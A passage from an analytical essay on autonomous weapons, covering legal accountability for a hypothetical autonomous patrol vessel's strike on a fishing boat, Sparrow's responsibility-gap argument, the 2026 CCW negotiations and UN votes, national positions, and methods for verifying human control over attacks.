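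UN-appointed experts gave a partly different account. They found that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). This could be compatible with an outdated building classification, but it would direct attention to different people and documents. The experts also concluded that the missiles hit their intended point, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and State Department rejected the findings. Shalev writes that Washington did not answer three letters from the experts.

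The Pentagon appointed a general officer from outside Central Command to investigate the strike on an Iranian school, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, but the department still controls publication. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, although officials had been saying for months that it was nearly complete, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but this would have little effect if the department can keep describing the investigation as unfinished.

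### Who could answer for the fishing boat

Whether a strike broke the law and who should answer for it are separate questions. For the Minab school strike, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examined the violation in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* and accountability in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

#### The state

The simplest case is against the state. The 1907 Hague rules and Additional Protocol I make a state responsible for the acts of its armed forces, so a claimant would not have to identify a guilty officer but would still have to show a breach of the law, such as a failure to take feasible precautions. An honest and reasonable mistake may not be a breach. Attacking a fishing boat without a working link, contrary to the navy's own limits, would be strong evidence that precautions had failed.

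A state that breaks the law of war must make full reparation, investigate possible war crimes by its forces, and prosecute where appropriate, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains. These duties are difficult to enforce because international courts usually need the state's consent and national courts often refuse claims about combat. The fishermen's families might receive a voluntary payment without any admission of fault.

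#### The commander

A court could convict the commander of a war crime only with proof of the commander's state of mind. Human Rights Watch uses the standard of deliberate or reckless conduct. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires "intent and knowledge", which the court's judges have interpreted as a stricter standard than recklessness. Carelessness is not enough under either standard.

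Suppose tests showed that the software mislabelled 5% of fishing boats, and the commander expected ten of them in the area. The chance of mislabelling at least one would be about 40%. A commander who knew this and still allowed unsupervised attacks on small boats could be reckless. One who had read only that the software was "99% accurate" might honestly have missed the danger, which looks more like negligence.

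In the Minab case, the UN experts judged that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". A state can have information scattered across several offices, but a criminal conviction requires proof of what the accused knew. The analyst's 2019 note is evidence against the institution but proves little about an officer who never saw it. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the experts could have said more to make their case convincing.

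Command responsibility is a separate basis for convicting a commander, for failing to control subordinates. A prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over them, that they committed or were about to commit a crime, and that the commander knew or had reason to know. The commander must also have failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. (The International Criminal Court's test for military commanders is "should have known".)

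The patrol vessel's software is not a subordinate that can commit a crime, so the doctrine does not apply to it directly. The doctrine could apply if a technician deliberately removed the drone's limits to kill fishermen and the commander ignored warnings. Extending it to machines would require new law, or at least a court willing to interpret existing law broadly.

Armed forces can discipline people for conduct that falls short of a war crime. US military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty. In 2015, an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but concluded that there had been no war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. NDTV reported that the revised US targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool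 they use. The doctrine establishes who is accountable within the armed forces, but a criminal conviction would still require proof of intent.

#### The supervisor

The supervisor could neither see the attack nor stop it, so punishing them for failing to intervene would be unfair. Punishment might be fair if the records showed that the supervisor had dismissed an alarm about the drone's limits before 04:10. Convicting them of a war crime would still require proof of intent or, under the broader standard, recklessness.

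Madeleine Elish, a researcher on technology and society, coined "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to blame the human nearest to an automated failure. The Patriot crews of 2003 risked being blamed this way before investigators looked at their training and equipment. Screen recordings are therefore as important for clearing supervisors as for accusing them.

#### The official who approved fielding

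An official who approved the vessel would be difficult to prosecute because the attack came months later and involved decisions by other people. A prosecutor would have to connect the approval to a crime and prove the official's intent or knowledge. Failing to conduct a weapons review breaches the state's duty under Article 36, but it is not itself a war crime.

Professional discipline needs less proof. If the official had received the 5% figure and approved attacks on small boats anyway, a signed copy of the test report would be damaging evidence. Three officials give approval in the American senior review, so each could claim to have relied on the others. Recording who accepted which risk would make that defence harder.

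#### The maker

An engineer who knowingly helped someone commit a war crime could be an accomplice, but that requires a crime by somebody else. An ordinary programming mistake would at most lead to a civil claim.

Even a civil claim could fail in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims about defective designs. This protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that only the contractor knew of. Relatives of people killed when the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. An appeals court dismissed their claims in 1992 because the case arose from combat.

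The maker's warnings are therefore important evidence. In the Minab case, Bloomberg's sources described how military users' expectations of software can come to differ from the contract. If the navy believed that the patrol software would detect an outdated limits file, but the maker had not promised this, each could reasonably say that the other should have checked.

### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow went further and argued that, once weapons are sufficiently autonomous, no one can fairly be held responsible for what they do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

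1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses its targets for its own reasons, which may have changed as it learned, so people cannot fully predict or control its choices.
3. The designers are not responsible for a wrong choice if they disclosed that the weapon might make one.
4. The commander is not responsible because the orders did not determine the choice.
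5. The machine is not responsible because it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

If this is right, nobody is responsible and using the weapon is unjust. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are not fully responsible for their actions but whom a commander may be unable to control fully.

The requirement that someone answer for every death is probably too strong. A missile's motor can fail despite careful work by everyone involved, and the resulting death does not by itself make the war unjust. Sparrow defends the requirement by arguing that respect for people in war requires someone to accept responsibility for killing them. His argument is stronger when an army adopts a weapon knowing that it will sometimes choose the wrong people.

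Sparrow was also writing about a more independent machine than the patrol vessel, which does not learn at sea and has a fixed list of targets. Its commander chooses the area, the time and the acceptable error rate. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, argued in 2013 that a human can be responsible for the decision to use an autonomous weapon without controlling each engagement. On this view, a commander who sends a weapon where it cannot tell civilians from combatants is responsible for taking that risk. This reply works well for reckless commanders but does not cover the commander who took every reasonable precaution and whose vessel still killed three fishermen.

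Champagne and Tonkens (2015) proposed that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. A named officer would then have a strong reason to ask difficult questions before signing. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty, and a court could not convict an officer of intending an attack just because they had signed.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Simpson and Müller argued that the important moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. They proposed that public authorities regulate its design, much as they do for other dangerous technology. This accounts for rare accidents better than looking for a culprit each time. But somebody must still decide how much risk a fishing crew should bear so that sailors can stay ashore, and the crew has no vote in that decision.

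Small risks still add up over many patrols. Even if each commander makes a defensible decision for one night, the navy could kill innocent people within a few months without anyone having been reckless.

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, proposed "war torts" for such cases in 2016. States would pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even without proof that anyone had intended it. The fishermen's families would receive compensation, and the navy would have a financial reason to reduce errors. But a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of using the weapon, so the families would still need an investigation to learn who had accepted the risk.

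## Rules that other governments and international bodies have adopted or proposed

The patrol vessel could pass every American review and then meet a similar vessel from a navy with much looser rules. Governments have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons since 2014, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and states could add one on autonomous weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal.

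Most proposals in Geneva follow a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Governments disagree about which weapons belong in each tier, how much a human must do, and whether the rules should be binding.

### The text agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the member states asked a group of government experts to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records that the experts held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. They agreed on a text on 4 September 2026.

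Its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system covers any "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by its operator. The contractor's argument that neither machine in the patrol case is an autonomous weapon fails under this definition, because the vessel that chooses the target and the drone that strikes it operate together.

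According to a UN transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said for the record that whether a system counts as autonomous depends only on its capability, not its purpose. If a company sold the patrol vessel as the version that needs human approval but left a mode in the software that can strike without it, the vessel would probably count as autonomous even when a human approved every attack.

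In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari worries that the definition may cover too much. He points out that an earlier draft covered only "functionally integrated" components, which suggested those that a weapon needs to work. That excluded a weather station that helps a missile battery but isn't necessary for firing. The chair said the new wording means the same thing, but Sari doubts it, because a sensor might now count as part of a weapon, and need a weapons review, merely because it can feed information into an attack. If the patrol vessel used data from a harbour radar, a lawyer might have to review the radar too. A better text would draw the boundary suggested earlier, based on whether a machine's output determines the attack.

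States also argued over the word "identify". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair put the word back into the December 2025 draft and added a paragraph to reassure those who feared it would narrow the definition. If the patrol supervisor confirmed that three contacts were corvettes and the vessel then chose which one to attack, a navy could claim that the weapon was exempt because a human had identified the ships. The capability test should defeat that claim if the software could also have identified them by itself.

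The same December draft (CCW GGE, 2025) also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will, the chair moved this phrase from the section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move matters because every state must already follow existing law, but a state can avoid a new obligation by not joining the instrument that creates it.

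The text adopted in September requires control and human judgment to ensure that these weapons are used lawfully, and it lists ways to exercise both. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that a weapon may act by itself within mission limits that a human authorised earlier. On that reading, the strike version could comply even if no supervisor approved anything during the patrol.

The experts removed several safeguards before adopting the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening it. The final version omits references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Only weeks earlier, the Red Cross had called the predictability and reliability requirements essential.

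The chair also deleted a paragraph on making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. He explained in another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without that paragraph, little in the text besides the legal review it calls for would stop a navy from building and storing an unlawful search version.

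### The Review Conference of November 2026

The text then went to the CCW's Review Conference, which is held every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations there, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners wanted states to negotiate a protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

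The UN talks on autonomous weapons did not produce a ban. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russian objections to the procedure forced several meetings to be cancelled, and that the talks continued past 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The states agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over two years.

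The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding treaty was "still open", Anews reported, while campaigners called the mandate "watered-down". The mandate goes further than the previous one, which let the experts write only elements of an instrument. But the states that prevented negotiations in 2026 can block a binding protocol in 2028 the same way.

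Supporters could write a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then adopt strict rules without persuading every military power. But the United States, Russia, China and India, which are among the countries most likely to build armed patrol vessels, joined neither treaty. The mine ban did make mines harder to sell and to justify in public, even for countries outside it, but several of Russia's neighbours have since withdrawn from the ban because they want mines for their own defence.

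### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopts resolutions on weapons by majority vote, but they do not bind states. Its First Committee, which includes every member state, votes on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | States against |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
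| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

China, Israel and Türkiye were among eight states that abstained in 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Fifteen states abstained in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), and eight abstained in 2025. The 2026 figures come from Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

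The vote totals have barely changed, although a vote in favour now implies support for stronger action. In 2023 states asked the Secretary-General for a report, and in 2026 they called for negotiations. The United States supported the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but has opposed the two since. It was also one of five states to vote against a broader resolution on military AI in December 2025, which passed with 167 votes, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

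Support for a resolution does not reliably show how many states want to negotiate in Geneva. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to start from the experts' draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 CCW members. Those 70 are about 55% of the CCW's 128 members, but decisions require consensus, so a single member can block negotiations.

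### The Red Cross proposal

The Red Cross wants a binding treaty to contain two rules that the experts' text lacks. The first, described earlier, would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as warships. The second would ban developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The Red Cross would also keep the experts' ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

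In its working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Soldiers become protected when they are wounded or surrender, and a machine may not detect that change. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons.

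The ban on targeting people would still allow the patrol vessel to sink a corvette with dozens of sailors aboard, because its software targets the hull. The rule is based on the likelihood of a mistake, which is higher with people because a fighter who drops a rifle may no longer be a lawful target, while a warship can't become a civilian ship so easily.

For small boats, the ban could depend on how the software responded to people on deck. If the vessel attacked boats when its camera detected armed men, people would be part of the target profile, and the weapon would be illegal. If the software used the detection of people only to call off attacks, the ban would probably not apply, but the restriction to military objectives by nature would still rule out attacks on most small boats.

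Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would also ban autonomous weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The strike version could fall under that ban whenever its satellite link failed.

### What the main governments want, and why

*International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu and Harjani, 2026) attributes the divisions among the experts to geopolitical tension and the interests of defence industries. If this explanation is right, better drafting alone will not produce a treaty.

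The United States considers existing law sufficient and prefers the word "judgment" to "control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that delegations were still sharply divided over the draft in March 2026, and that several states wanted binding language on both judgment and control. The best American argument is that a weapon should be judged by its results. A gun that automatically stops a missile heading for a crowded port saves civilians, and a rule that a human must control every shot could forbid that gun. This is a good argument against such a rule, but the two-tier approach can permit the gun and still restrict a vessel that hunts ships.

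Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It also thinks autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Different weapons do need different controls, which is Russia's best point. But if only the state using a weapon can judge whether its controls are adequate, a navy could count a signed approval before the weapon departs as "human control", and other states would have no grounds to object.

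China abstained in 2023 and has supported a ban for years, but it defines the banned weapons very narrowly. Its 2018 paper for the CCW listed five features:

- enough payload to kill
- no human intervention or control during the whole task
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate killing, whatever the conditions or targets
- learning that expands its abilities beyond what humans expect

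If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, it would restrict almost no one, since few commanders want a weapon they cannot stop that kills at random. A second Chinese paper, in 2022, called such weapons "unacceptable" and described "acceptable" ones as always under human control and open to suspension at any time. The strike version fits neither description during a 40-minute outage. It is not "acceptable" because nobody ashore can suspend it, and it is not "unacceptable" because it does not learn or kill indiscriminately. China's best reason for such a narrow ban is that rival powers might all accept it and could agree on rules for the remaining weapons later.

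India voted against the 2023 resolution, and Human Rights Watch lists it with Israel, Russia and the United States among the states that have repeatedly blocked treaty talks. India warns against stigmatising a technology that also has peaceful uses. Its strongest reason is probably security, because it has armed rivals on two borders and could not be sure they would keep the same promises.

Britain wants to preserve the consensus reached in September. At the preparatory meeting, it called the CCW "uniquely suited" to this work and stressed the need for legal, military and technical expertise. Rules are more likely to change weapons if the countries that build the weapons help write them, but the most reluctant of those countries then determines how strict the rules can be.

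Austria, one of the leading supporters of a treaty, warned the same meeting of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Existing law leaves room for such differences. For example, there is no agreed maximum error rate. Supporters also want to act before navies buy thousands of autonomous weapons and train their crews to depend on them. In 1995, CCW states banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. That precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because no major power had built its war plans around blinding lasers, whereas several now expect to rely on autonomy.

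### The four versions under each proposal

The table treats each proposal as if it were binding.

| Proposal | Scouting | Approval | Strike | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' text of September 2026 | Left alone | Left alone, unless the same software can also strike without approval | Limited | Limited, or banned if nobody can anticipate its effects |
| Red Cross | Left alone | Left alone if the attack follows promptly | Limited to targets such as warships; banned if it targets people | The same, and banned if the area is too large to predict what it will hit |
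| Stop Killer Robots | Left alone | Left alone if the human has real control | Limited while the link works; probably banned when it fails | Probably banned |
| China's two categories | Left alone | Left alone | Acceptable while the link works; in neither category when it fails | Acceptable only if people can stop the drone; otherwise in neither category |

None of the proposals would stop a vessel from launching camera drones on its own. They differ most on strikes. Under the experts' text, a navy would have to convince its own lawyers that it can anticipate and limit a strike's effects. It could make a respectable case if the target list covered one class of corvette, the area were small and the permission lasted half an hour. It could not if the list included small boats, because the software easily confuses attack craft with smuggling and fishing boats.

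### The Political Declaration and the summits

States have also made promises that are not legally binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. More than 50 states endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but Russia, China and India did not.

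The declaration covers all military AI, so it would apply to all four versions of the patrol case, but it would ban none of them. States that endorse it undertake to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train staff to recognise automation bias, test systems throughout their service, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These commitments resemble the American principles of 2020, and a navy that followed them would catch many of the faults described earlier. But the declaration sets no thresholds for meeting them, and nobody checks whether states comply. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version omitted this provision.

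A separate series of summits, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), has brought together governments, companies and researchers:

| Summit | Document | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A general call to action | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | A "blueprint for action" with more specific commitments | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
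| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 20 principles on responsibility, testing, training and oversight | 35 of the 85 states present, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China |

Support fell as the documents became more specific, but a change in American policy may also explain the decline. The third summit took place weeks after Hegseth issued his new strategy. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would gain if all showed restraint but fears being the only one to do so, and a non-binding promise does little to remove that fear.

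The summits have still been useful for countries that want to cooperate. Britain and the Netherlands, for example, can agree on how to test an uncrewed vessel without China's signature, and each can then make better use of the other's results when they buy the same model.

### The British model

British policy starts from the risks of AI in general, whereas the American directive starts from whether a system is an autonomous weapon. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence adopted five principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. In November 2024 it turned them into instructions in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which covers all AI in defence, from office programs to weapons, throughout a system's life. Each major defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess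 the ethical risks and refer the more serious ones to more senior people.

A British project team would therefore have to assess even the scouting version of the patrol vessel. This is sensible, because software that wrongly reports a fishing boat as an attack craft can lead a human to order an attack on it. In the United States, the scouting version would not need senior review. However, the American directive names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon and lists what they must verify, while a risk assessment depends more on whether the project team recognises the danger.

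The 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. British ministers have also said that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, but they declined to define the term, despite criticism from a House of Lords committee in 2023. Without a definition, a minister could describe the strike version as fully autonomous because no human selects the target, or as acceptable because an officer set the target class, area and time. The experts' text would give Parliament a definition to check such a claim against.

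### Telling a supervised drone from an unsupervised one

The version that waits for human approval and the version that strikes without it can use the same patrol vessel, drones and radio. The only difference may be a line of code that makes the software wait, and an engineer could remove it in minutes. Inspectors can count missiles by looking into a silo, but they could photograph every part of the vessel without learning which version it runs.

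Reading the code would help only until the next update, and governments are unlikely to allow it. When Türkiye joined the consensus in September, it insisted that the text should not require anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Governments have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since an enemy who knew how the software recognises a corvette could disguise one.

#### Records of each attack

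In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep evidence of human control over each attack and protect it with cryptography. For the patrol vessel, the record might contain the picture the supervisor saw, the time and the supervisor's digital signature. The navy would immediately send a hash of the record to an international body, so any later change to the record would be detectable while its contents stayed secret.

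Inspectors could then ask to see a random sample of the records. Suppose a navy declared 400 attacks, and no human had approved 40 of them. A sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of the 40. The navy would not know which records the inspectors would choose, so it could not prepare only the records of attacks that a human had approved.

A navy could cheat in two ways. It could leave an attack out of its records, although wreckage or a survivor might expose the omission, or it could let software sign with the supervisor's key. A physical key that needs a fingerprint would make the second harder, but it still would not prove that the supervisor had looked at the picture. The records are therefore more useful for helping an honest navy answer an accusation than for catching a dishonest one.

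#### Demonstrations and evidence from combat

A navy could invite observers to a trial and let them choose when to jam an armed drone's satellite link. If the drone turned back every time, the observers would know that this version of the software respected the rule, but the navy could load different software the next day. A circuit that physically prevents the weapon from firing without a human's signed approval would be more convincing, because replacing hardware across a fleet takes longer and leaves more traces than changing software.

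In war, the other side could jam the drones' link to get some evidence of whether a human selects their targets. If the drones then attacked ships that had entered the area after the link failed, no remote supervisor could have selected those ships. An attack on a ship that was already in view would be ambiguous, because a human might have approved that target before the link failed.

The pace of attacks can also show whether people chose the targets. If 200 drones chose and struck 200 separate targets within a minute and the navy had five supervisors on duty, the supervisors would have had an average of 1.5 seconds for each decision. Unless people had approved the targets in advance, either software selected them or the approvals were a formality. This method works best for swarms and is useless for a vessel with two armed drones.

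#### Rules that outsiders can check

Outsiders can check compliance with some rules without knowing anything about the software. If a treaty restricted autonomous weapons to warships and other military objectives by nature, a sunken fishing boat would show that something had gone wrong, though a navy could still claim that a human had chosen the target. The treaty could close that gap by presuming a violation unless the navy produced a record of the human's approval. States could also ban autonomous attacks in busy shipping lanes, where satellites and merchant crews would see many of the results.

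Critics argue that a treaty nobody can fully verify would restrict only the countries that keep their promises. This is a serious objection if cheating could bring a decisive advantage, as it might in a battle between large swarms. It is less serious for the patrol vessel, which would lose very little time under the arrangement described earlier because it could ask for approval while the armed drone was on its way. Much of the law of war, including the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, also lacks inspectors. States follow such rules partly because their own officers, courts and allies expect them to.

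Rival navies could begin with a limited agreement like the one the United States and the Soviet Union made in 1972, which set signals and safe distances for their warships and aircraft. The two countries later met every year to discuss complaints. A similar agreement today could require uncrewed vessels to identify themselves by radio, armed drones to stay a minimum distance from other countries' ships in peacetime, and each navy to provide a contact who can order a recall. Each navy could check the first two rules with its own radar and radio, and the third by calling the contact.
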